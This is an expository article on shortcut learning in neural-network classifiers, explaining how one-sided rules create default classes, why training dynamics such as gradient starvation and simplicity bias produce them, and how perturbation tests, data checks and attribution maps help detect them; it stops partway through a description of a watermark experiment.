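# Shortcut learning in classifiers and how input perturbations detect it

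## Shortcuts, and classes that are predicted by default

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn a decision rule, called a shortcut, that works on data like their training data but fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cow is not standing on grass, because it has learned to detect the grass. Comparable failures occur in language processing, medical diagnosis and hiring software. They are hard to find because a system that relies on a shortcut can score very well on the usual tests.

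A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, can score well even if it has learned to recognise only some of its classes and gives the remaining label to everything else. Engineers can detect this with a perturbation test, in which they change a chosen part of the input, record how the predictions change, and count the predictions for each class separately.

### Scores, probabilities and counts

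A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a scan, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the input through many steps of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control these steps, called weights, are set during training. The early steps turn the raw input into features, which are numbers that represent properties such as an edge, a colour or a turn of phrase. The last step combines the features into one score, called a logit, for each class.

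The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the simplest case, where each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias. If every feature is zero, the score equals the bias, which the textbook calls the model's "default prediction".

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probability of class i is exp(h_i) / Σ exp(h_j), where h_i is the score of class i. In an example from Google's teaching page *Neural networks*, a network that receives a picture of a pear gives 0.63 to "pear", 0.19 to "apple", 0.12 to "orange" and 0.06 to "grape". Softmax probabilities always add up to 1. If the picture showed a bicycle, the network would still divide all the probability among the four fruits, because it has no "none of these" class. The fixed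 total also means that a class can gain probability just because the scores of the others fall, without any evidence in its favour.

During training, developers feed the network labelled examples and adjust the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. Because the loss depends only on this probability, it does not measure how the network arrived at its prediction.

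A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Accuracy is the share of all examples that lie on the diagonal, where the true and predicted classes match. Per-class accuracy, also called recall, is the same share within a single row. Google points out that if only 1% of examples are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" has an accuracy of 99%. Its per-class accuracies are 100% for negatives and 0% for positives. Accuracy can also hide this failure when the classes are the same size. On a balanced two-class test, a model that always predicts the same class scores 50%, and random guessing scores about the same. Per-class accuracy distinguishes the two, because random guessing gets about half of each class right, while the constant prediction gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong.

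### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before, and illustrate them with a toy dataset. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and shows a white star or a white moon. In the 4,000 training images, the 2,000 stars always appear in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the 2,000 moons always appear in the top left or bottom right.

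The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel anywhere", which fails because moons are white too. A smaller set within it contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these rules overfit, meaning that they work only on those particular images, as a memorised list of them would. Developers guard against overfitting by splitting the data at random before training and keeping one part for testing. This is called an i.i.d. test because both parts come from the same source by the same procedure, which makes the test examples independent and identically distributed with the training examples.

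Rules that pass the i.i.d. test form an even smaller set, which includes shortcuts. The innermost set contains the intended rules, the ones people had in mind when they set the task. They also pass an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

At least three rules for telling stars from moons pass the i.i.d. test: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. People would use shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel position, and it got 100% of the training images right. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed at random positions over the whole canvas, because it had learned to classify by location.

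No i.i.d. test, however large, could have revealed this, because the shape rule and the location rule give the same answer on every image that the original source can produce. They differ only on images that the source never produces, such as a star in the top left. Real data include some images on which a shortcut fails, but too few to help much. If 1% of cow photographs have no grass, a rule that detects grass loses one percentage point of accuracy on cows, which is unlikely to alarm anyone.

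Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. It scored 100% even when the shapes were in random positions. This result does not show that the network had learned shape, because an o.o.d. test can rule out only those shortcuts whose cue it changes. The test moved the shapes without resizing them, so a network that counted white pixels would have done just as well.

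A cue is any property of the input that a classifier can use. Shape is an intended cue for stars and moons, and location is a shortcut cue because it only happens to go with the label in the data. Which cue is intended depends on the task, not on the pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) shows this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water or land in the background is a shortcut cue if the task is to classify the bird, but it would be the intended cue if the task were to classify the habitat, and the bird would then be the shortcut cue.

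Their survey distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which people often confuse. A correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature is spurious, whether it comes from the world (waterbirds really do spend more time near water) or from the way someone collected the data (a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures). It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, so an engineer who finds the signature in the dataset still has to test the model. The survey treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as the same phenomenon as shortcut learning. The term comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to the questioner's posture and face.

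*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) still uses this definition, describing shortcuts as rules that hold within the training distribution and fail outside it. In its experiments, shortcut learning was spread throughout the network, so an engineer has no single layer to inspect. That is some reason to test a network through its inputs and outputs.

### Rules that recognise only one class

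Many shortcuts give each class its own cue. A bird classifier, for example, can use water backgrounds to predict waterbirds and land backgrounds to predict landbirds. But a network can solve a two-class problem with only one cue. If every example belongs to one of the two classes, a network that detects class A and predicts class B otherwise will classify every example correctly, even if it has learned nothing about B.

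A one-sided rule is a form of shortcut that looks for the cues of only some classes and assigns every input without those cues to a default class. If a classifier looks for the usual cue of class A and predicts class B by default, it labels anything without that cue as B, including examples of A and inputs that belong to neither class. This can happen even when the cue for A is an intended one. For example, a network could correctly detect webbed feet but still classify every bird with hidden feet as a landbird.

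A one-sided rule is sometimes right. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that do not. All the images also contained between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours. The network's score for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on red and blue and a negative weight on green, so it stayed high unless the image contained green. The task defines that class by an absence, so there was nothing else to learn. "Landbird" is not defined by an absence, and neither is "benign" if the label is supposed to rest on what benign tissue looks like.

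In the mechanism that Hesse and colleagues call encoded absence, adding a concept to the input lowers a neuron's activation. This is the closest established idea to a one-sided rule, though it describes single neurons rather than whole classifiers. In their experiment, standard attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed to a prediction, marked the red and blue pixels for the "no green" class but did not show the role of green. Someone relying on such a map could easily believe that the network had found positive evidence for its default class.

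The literature has no settled name for the one-sided rule, so anyone searching for earlier work has to try several terms. "Sink class" comes closest to a standard one. It comes from a paper on fake-image detectors, *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023), and *SimLBR* (2026) still uses it. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) uses "asymmetry phenomenon". *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) uses "asymmetric bias learning", which also covers reliance on the subject matter of the pictures.

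*What do CNN neurons learn* (Dai, 2020) reports an early sign of a default class. Dai trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with 92.7% accuracy on held-out images, and then tested it on images of other things. It labelled 93.1% of ships, 91.9% of planes and every image of random noise "cat", but labelled 72.5% of horses "dog". This is roughly what one would expect from a network that detects dogs and labels everything else "cat", since horses resemble dogs more than ships do. The evidence is only suggestive, because ships and noise are very different from the training images.

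Dai also looked for the cause, using a ten-class network that labelled nearly all noise "bird". "Bird" did not have the largest constant, and the weighted sums for noise were not small. These findings contradict the explanation that noise activates no features, so that the scores shrink to their constants and the class with the largest constant wins. Retraining from other starting weights, and with other architectures, produced "bird" again. Dai suspected the dataset but did not establish the cause. An engineer therefore cannot identify the default class just by finding the largest constant, as one could in the textbook's linear model with all features at zero.

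### What each rule predicts when the cue is gone

Rules that agree on all ordinary data may disagree once someone removes a cue. A small calculation with the bird photographs shows how. Let *water* be 1 if the picture shows water and 0 if it does not, and let *land* work the same way. Here are two possible networks:

- Two-sided: the waterbird score is 4 × *water*, and the landbird score is 4 × *land*.
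- One-sided: the waterbird score is 8 × *water* − 4, and the landbird score is always 0.

With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. In both networks, an ordinary picture of a waterbird on water or a landbird on land gives a difference of 4 in favour of the correct class, which therefore gets a probability of 98.2%. The two networks produce identical labels, probabilities and loss on every ordinary picture, so neither the training loss nor an i.i.d. test can distinguish them. The next step is to erase the background and leave the bird.

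| Rule | Waterbird, water erased | Landbird, land erased |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: the bird itself | "Waterbird", as before | "Landbird", as before |
| Two-sided shortcut: water or land | 50% for each label | 50% for each label |
| One-sided shortcut: water, otherwise landbird | "Landbird" at 98.2% | "Landbird" at 98.2%, as before |

The one-sided rule misclassifies every waterbird as a landbird, the default class, and still classifies every landbird correctly. Its confidence in these errors is as high as in its correct answers.

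Real networks seldom produce an exact tie. If the two-sided network has a constant of 0.5 in favour of "landbird", it also labels every erased picture "landbird", and its confusion matrix looks the same as the one-sided rule's. But erasing the land behind a landbird lowers the two-sided network's probability of "landbird" from 99% to 62%, while the one-sided network's output does not change. It is therefore useful to record probabilities along with labels, and to perturb the suspected default class as well as the class whose cue is under suspicion.

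Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions, adding a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. On test images with the same arrangement, the network labelled 100% of the benign and 99% of the malignant lesions correctly. Without the patches, accuracy on malignant lesions was still 99%, but on benign lesions it dropped to 4%. A missing patch was enough for the network to answer "malignant", even when the lesion showed no sign of malignancy. Its average accuracy was 51%, the same as for the stars and moons at random positions. But nearly all of its errors were on benign lesions, whereas a location rule would misclassify about half the stars and half the moons.

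## Why training can stop once one class is recognisable

The one-sided and two-sided bird networks were equally accurate on ordinary pictures, so accuracy does not explain why training would produce a one-sided rule. A model with two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand.

### A model with one cue

Suppose a cue appears in every example of class A and in no example of class B. Let *a* be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The model gives A the score *s* = *wa* + *b*, where *w* is the cue's weight and *b* is a constant, and always gives B a score of 0. Softmax over these two scores reduces to the logistic function, so the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) and the probability of B is 1 minus that.

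Before training, *w* and *b* are 0, and the model gives each class a probability of 50% on every input. If training reaches *w* = 10 and *b* = −5, an example of A scores 5 and an example of B scores −5, so the model gives the correct class 99.3% in both cases. The loss is then about 0.007 on every example, down from 0.69 at the start. The model uses no evidence for B. It predicts B whenever the cue for A is missing, because the score is then equal to *b*, which is negative.

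The examples of B may well contain a cue of their own, which training could still pick up. How fast that happens depends on the error signal, which is the slope of the loss with respect to a score. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) gives this slope for softmax with cross-entropy as the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to this error times the value of the weight's feature. On an example of B, the error in A's score has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067, so the weight of B's cue now changes about 75 times more slowly. The error never reaches zero, but by this time the accuracy is 100%, the loss curve looks flat, and most engineers would stop training.

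### When B has a cue too

This argument assumes that the model learned A's cue first. If it instead learns from both cues from the start, and B's cue is as strong as A's, then by symmetry both weights grow at the same rate, the constant stays at 0, and the model learns a two-sided rule.

Suppose B's cue is ten times weaker, so that its feature has the value 0.1 instead of 1 when the cue is present. A faint texture might compare with a bright patch in this way. Each step then changes the cue's weight by a tenth as much, and each unit of weight moves the score by a tenth as much, so the cue's contribution grows a hundred times more slowly for the same errors. The constant is not slowed in this way, and it contributes most of the score for B.

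The table shows the result of training that starts from zero, takes small steps on an equal number of examples of each class, and stops when examples of B reach 99.3%.

| Strength of B's cue, relative to A's | Weight of A's cue | Part of B's lead due to the constant | Part of B's lead due to its cue | Prediction with both cues erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 50% for each class |
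| 0.5 | 7.74 | 2.45 | 2.55 | "B" at 92% |
| 0.1 | 10.25 | 4.85 | 0.15 | "B" at 99.2% |

One-sidedness is therefore a matter of degree. With a cue of half strength, the model uses the cue but already has B as a fairly confident default. Longer training hardly changes the proportions between the contributions, because they all grow together, and more and more slowly.

Both cues in this example predict the label perfectly, but the network can extract one more easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease of extraction availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. The paper found, in both experiments and theory, that a network can rely on a more available cue even when it is less predictive. An engineer who ranks suspected cues only by correlation with the label can therefore miss the one the network uses.

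### More than two classes

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a network with K classes can give one class a constant score and learn cues only for the other K − 1.

Suppose a network has ten classes. It gives each of the first nine a score of 12 when that class's cue is present and 0 otherwise, and it always gives the tenth a score of 7. The network then assigns the correct class a probability of 99.3% for examples of the first nine classes and 99.2% for examples of the tenth. If someone erases the cue from an example of one of the first nine, the network predicts the tenth class with a probability of 99.2%.

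The network cannot leave out a second class in this way. If two classes had no cues, the network would give every example of either class the same pair of scores, and the loss on those examples would stay high until it learned to tell the two apart. A one-sided rule therefore ignores half of the classes in a two-class problem but only a tenth in a ten-class problem.

### Gradient starvation

The idea that one cue can use up the error from which a network would learn another is called gradient starvation. The gradient is the collection of slopes that training follows. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term for two cues of the same class. In their model, every example of class 1 contains the first cue, a fraction λ also contains the second, and no example of class 2 contains either. When the network has reached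 a confidence of 1 − δ on class 1, its confidence on an input that shows only the second cue is at most

1 / (1 + exp(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

For λ = 0.1 and a confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%, even though the second cue never appears in the other class.

In one experiment, researchers brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a dataset, then trained a network on the result. The network scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training photographs, but the network had not learned to use them well enough to classify unaltered photographs reliably.

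Their mathematics also shows that starvation between classes does not occur if examples of the two classes activate different neurons at the start. Training on one class then does not affect what the network learns about the other, and the network learns a cue for each. Their network has no constants. Removing the constant from the two-class model above has the same effect, because examples of each class then train only the weight of that class's cue. A one-sided rule needs something present in both classes, such as a constant or a common feature, that can stand in for evidence of B.

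*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave the idea a general definition, in which cue *i* starves cue *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the trained network's response to *j*. The paper proves that when the learning of two cues is coupled, the stronger cue starves the weaker one in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights. Strength is squared in this result for the same reason that weakness counted twice above.

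The paper's best-known illustration is a two-moons experiment, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. The experimenters then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the data points. Longer training, a different optimiser, different architectures and the usual methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

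A penalty on large scores helped, which is good evidence that high confidence was part of the cause, because the penalty prevents the network from becoming very confident from one cue. The same penalty helped on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the experimenters had tuned the penalty with access to the test condition. The penalised network had learned the shapes of the digits but still used colour, since it scored 9.4% on coloured images without digits, the same as the ordinary network.

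### Simplicity bias

Networks can settle for a single cue because it is simple, not just because it is strong. Simplicity bias is their tendency to rely on the simplest sufficient cue, even when more complex cues work equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures complexity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one of its datasets, one feature can separate the classes with a single threshold, while several others can each separate them with a more complex boundary. Randomising the simple feature reduced the trained networks to guessing, but randomising all the complex features at once did not change how well the networks ranked the two classes.

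Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes, and the features are independent within each class, the trained network depends on that feature alone, even when many others would also suffice. They found a milder form on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where their classifier's predictions depended mostly on 150 directions in its input. Swapping the content of those directions between pictures changed 99.8% of predictions, while swapping everything else changed 13%.

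Simplicity bias alone does not produce a default class. The network in the theorem has two kinds of neuron, one that favours the first class when the feature is positive and one that favours the second when it is negative, so setting the feature to zero produces a tie. A default class can arise when the simple cue is either present or absent, like a patch or a watermark, because its absence then has to indicate the other class.

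Some classes may also be simpler to recognise than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that such differences between groups can cause harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Balancing the number of examples therefore does not prevent a classifier from learning a one-sided rule.

### Exceptions can keep training going

So far A's cue has been perfect, but suppose that 1% of the examples of A lack it. With *w* = 10 and *b* = −5, the model gives each of these a 0.7% probability of being A, so its error is 0.993, about 148 times the error on any other example. A model that uses only A's cue can do no better than give every input without the cue a 1% probability of being A. The examples of B then keep an error of 1% however long training lasts, so the weight of B's cue keeps growing.

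In the small model this eventually reverses the rule. Only B's cue can separate the exceptions from B, so with unlimited training the model comes to detect B and predict A by default. A large network has other ways to deal with exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with one cue that always matched the label, a shortcut cue that was ten times larger but matched it only 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut's relation to the label was reversed. It used the shortcut for most of the training data and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

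The preference for the shortcut remained after 50,000 passes through the data, so starvation alone cannot explain it. Puli and colleagues attribute it to the solution that training approaches in the long run, which achieves a fixed minimum margin (the lead of the correct class) with the smallest possible weights. A large cue needs only a small weight, so that solution relies on it more. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that margins do not fully explain the preference. In their linear networks, a cue shared by a large cluster of examples was learned faster and still had more influence after training, even when a penalty controlled the margin. The effect depended on variation among the examples within each cluster.

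LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the process from beginning to end in a two-layer network. The intended rule is whether two inputs differ, and a third input is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share of examples. They proved that the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Most examples then have large margins and small errors, which suppresses learning of the intended rule. The final network correctly classifies nearly all the examples where the shortcut matches the label and misclassifies nearly all the exceptions, even with enough data to have learned the intended rule if there were no shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that the 2020 work did not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training, and this proof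 supplies that step for one model.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network learned the intended rule later in training but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which a stronger shortcut helped a network learn the true rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. A two-layer network learned the true rule in none of 30 runs when the shortcut agreed with the label half the time, and in 23 of 30 runs when it agreed 90% of the time. They suggest that the network quickly stopped learning from the easy examples, so the exceptions to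 the shortcut dominated the gradient. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. A one-layer network did worse with the stronger shortcut, its successes falling from 10 of 30 runs to none.

An engineer therefore cannot use a low loss or the number of exceptions in the data to tell whether a network has learned anything beyond its first cue. The network is least likely to have done so when there are no exceptions, because then no example has a large error left.

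### Being drawn to a shortcut and failing because of it

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) distinguishes three events that people often treat as one: training gives a shortcut some weight, the classifier starts to follow the shortcut, and the classifier makes more errors as a result. The paper's model has an intended cue and a shortcut cue of equal size, and training penalises large weights.

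If the intended cue is always right, a classifier gives some weight to a shortcut that has any positive correlation with the label, but it gives the intended cue more. It then makes no errors, even if the shortcut is misleading in new data. Puli and colleagues saw failures despite a perfect intended cue because their shortcut was ten times larger and the noise features allowed memorisation.

If the intended cue is sometimes wrong, the classifier uses whichever cue was more reliable in training. In one of Li's examples, the intended cue is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, so the classifier uses the shortcut. The shortcut is still the better cue on new data where it is right 85% of the time, but on data where it is right only 35% of the time, the classifier does worse than guessing.

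The stronger a shortcut is relative to the intended cue, the less often it must agree with the label to dominate. In the linear model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut dominates when its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the intended cue, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended cue.

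A one-sided rule, which predicts A when A's cue is present and B otherwise, fails when an example of A lacks the cue or an example of B has it. A perturbation test can show that a classifier follows a cue, but the number of errors it makes in use depends on how often such examples occur.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) formally defines a shortcut feature. A core feature has the same value for two inputs exactly when they have the same label. The definition compares two features using pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For each kind of pair, it measures how much more or less often the classifier gives both inputs the same label than it should. The feature whose differences lead the classifier to wrongly give different labels to more pairs is a shortcut relative to the other. The size of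 the bias ranges from 0 to 1.

The definition is useful for measurement but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, every classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0% and 100% has some shortcut feature. The classifier's own output usually qualifies as one. The definition also treats both values of a feature alike, so it does not distinguish a rule that uses both water and land from one that uses only water.

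### Other reasons why a network favours one class

A network that predicts one class for most altered inputs need not have learned a one-sided rule. It may instead show base-rate reversion, where predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the label frequencies of the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed this across eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The predictions drifted towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network can make without using the input. Under cross-entropy loss, this solution equals the label frequencies. The more easily a simple classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training data, the closer the network's predictions came to this solution.

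They traced the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that fit the learned weights poorly and shrink from layer to layer, until the constants dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone gave a prediction close to the label frequencies. This tendency has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which an attacker has designed to cause errors. Developers can use the drift by training a network so that its constant answer is cautious.

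In a two-class problem with balanced labels, reversion moves the probabilities for a badly damaged input towards 50% each, while a strongly one-sided rule gives the default class about the same confidence as on its ordinary examples. With unbalanced labels, the two are harder to tell apart. If 95% of the training scans were benign, reversion alone would give "benign" a probability of about 95% on a badly damaged scan. Retraining on equal numbers of each class removes this ambiguity.

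The constants that Kang and colleagues measured do not look like the −5 of the two-class model, which would give B a probability of 99.3% despite balanced labels. In a real network, the default prediction may come from features that nearly every input contains rather than from a constant, as it did from red and blue pixels for the "no green" class of Hesse and colleagues. If so, replacing a whole picture with grey could remove the default along with the cue, so erasing only the cue is a safer way to look for a one-sided rule.

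The other alternative is a bias that exists before training. In *Initial Guessing Bias* (2024), Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi showed that an untrained network can assign nearly all inputs to one class, even when it has no constants. They passed photographs of cats and dogs through many small networks with random weights. Networks of one design usually split the pictures about evenly, while networks with two common components, ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region), usually gave all the pictures the same label. Greater depth and some ways of scaling the input data made an existing bias worse. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) explains that the strong form of this bias occurs when the random weights shift the scores of different classes apart by more than the scores vary from one input to the next.

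Training on balanced data has to remove most of this bias before the network can be accurate. Francazi and colleagues give an upper limit on accuracy of 1 − (G − 1/K), where G is the share of inputs assigned to the most favoured of K classes. If a two-class network gives 90% of inputs the same label, its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A network that scores 99% on a balanced test must therefore have very little of the bias left on ordinary inputs, but the limit does not apply to altered inputs.

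Whether a network learns more than one class can depend on the loss. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tracked each class while training a ten-class image network that initially gave almost all its probability to one class. With cross-entropy, the average probabilities evened out at about 10% during the first pass through the data, and then all the classes improved together. With a loss designed for mislabelled data, which ignores any example whose correct class gets a probability of 10% or less, the favoured class kept its perfect accuracy while accuracy on the others stayed low.

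Retraining from several sets of random starting weights helps to show whether initial guessing bias is the cause, because the class it favours changes with the weights. A default label that comes from unequal cues in the data should usually stay the same. Dai's network labelled noise "bird" again after such retraining, which is evidence against initial guessing bias.

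## Deciding which cues to suspect

A perturbation test covers only the cues an engineer has thought to change. The engineer can look for candidate cues in the data or in the trained classifier. Checking the data takes little effort, but it shows only which shortcuts were available. Engineers often use attribution maps to find out which shortcuts a classifier relies on, but these maps have performed poorly in several controlled experiments.

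### Collection and processing

The cheapest check is to write down how the examples of each class got into the dataset: who recorded them, with what equipment, and what software did to the files afterwards. Any difference between the classes is a suspect. Such a list could have pointed to several well-known shortcuts before anyone trained a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, in *Patch Shortcuts*, mention Covid-19 classifiers that used hospital-specific cues outside the lungs. Text has similar cases. Classifiers of film reviews learned to largely ignore the review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", according to Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These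 Shortcuts?*

The list takes little time to make but requires records that many datasets lack. It also misses differences that people believe they have removed. For example, developers usually resize all images to the same dimensions, which seems to eliminate differences in original resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that resizing leaves slight traces that depend on the original size. Networks could use these traces to tell which dataset an image came from, even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

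### Predicting the label or the source

An engineer can find undocumented differences between classes by training a small model to predict the label from information that should be useless, such as width, height, file size, date or a thin strip of the image border. If the classes are the same size and the border alone gives 80% accuracy on held-out images, something in the border is correlated with the label. This check takes minutes, but it misses any cue that the engineer left out of the small model's input. It also tests only the data, not the trained classifier, which may have ignored the border. An isolation test checks the trained classifier by showing it only the border.

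If the data come from several sources, the engineer can also train a network to predict the source. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) did this with three large collections of web images. The network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. This strongly suggests that much of the difference between the collections lies in details people do not notice.

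Classifiers can tell image collections apart partly by their subject matter. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) assigned each image to the collection in which its type of object was most common, and this rule was right 50.41% of the time without any training. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the classifiers' remaining success to traces of resolution. When they grouped the images by content, without using source labels, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. They conclude that accuracy at predicting an image's source overstates how much the collections differ in content. This is less of a problem for someone looking for shortcuts, because a classifier can exploit a trace of resizing as easily as a difference in content.

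A source that a classifier can recognise matters only if it also predicts the label. Suppose that two classes are the same size, and that one hospital supplied 90% of class A and 10% of class B. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would be 90% accurate. If the hospital had supplied the same share of both classes, recognising it would not help. This is worth checking in medicine, where sources can be recognisable. Saleknia and Sabokrou report that earlier researchers identified the source dataset of brain scans with 71.5% accuracy.

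The engineer can run the same check on the trained classifier by freezing its weights and training one new layer to predict the source from its features. High accuracy is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the features can contain information about the source that the classifier's original last layer doesn't use. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reached about 78% accuracy this way with features learned without source labels. All of these source checks need data from more than one source. With several sources, the engineer can also hold out one whole dataset from training and test on it, as researchers have done with classifiers of malicious prompts.

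### How an attribution map works

An attribution map gives each pixel or word a number for its contribution to a prediction, usually displayed as a colour. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the slope of the class's score with respect to each input value. A large slope means a small change in that value would change the score a lot. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so each word has many slopes, which a map must combine into one number. Gradient L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

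Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the input value itself. Integrated Gradients starts from an uninformative input, the baseline, such as a black image. It moves from there to the real input in small steps and averages the slopes along the way. The contribution of input value x_i is then

(x_i − b_i) × average slope,

where b_i is the baseline's value. The contributions add up, apart from rounding, to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. LIME works differently: it masks random sets of words many times, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. The weights of that model become the map.

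### Planted words in text

These methods often disagree, and engineers seldom know which is right because they do not know what the network uses. Researchers at Google solved this problem by planting a shortcut. In the version Filippova and Ebert (2022) describe, the researchers inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into copies of sentences from film reviews. The label was negative if "zeroa" came first and positive if "onea" came first. Adding these copies made the dataset 20% larger. The researchers also put just one of the words into some ordinary sentences without changing the label, so that only the pair and its order were informative.

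The researchers confirmed that the network had learned the rule by testing it on a set where the planted words determined every label. It scored about 100%, while a network trained on the original data scored 50%. They then took the two words that each method ranked most important in each test sentence and measured precision, the share that were planted words. A random ranking would score about 0.1 on sentences of this length. The table compares BERT, a transformer, with an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence.

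| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The best method for one network was the worst for the other. Precision also depended on the method's settings and the type of cue. On BERT, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from a mask symbol to a padding symbol lowered its precision from 0.71 to 0.14. In the LSTM, Gradient × Input always found a single planted word, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews where the cue was two words.

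Bastings and colleagues tested only one trained network per condition, so small differences in these numbers mean little. The large differences are enough reason for an engineer to repeat the protocol on their own architecture before choosing a method. The protocol measures whether a map highlights a cue that the network uses, but not how often a map highlights a cue that the network ignores.

### Watermarks that carry no information

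Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for such false alarms with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on 50% of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

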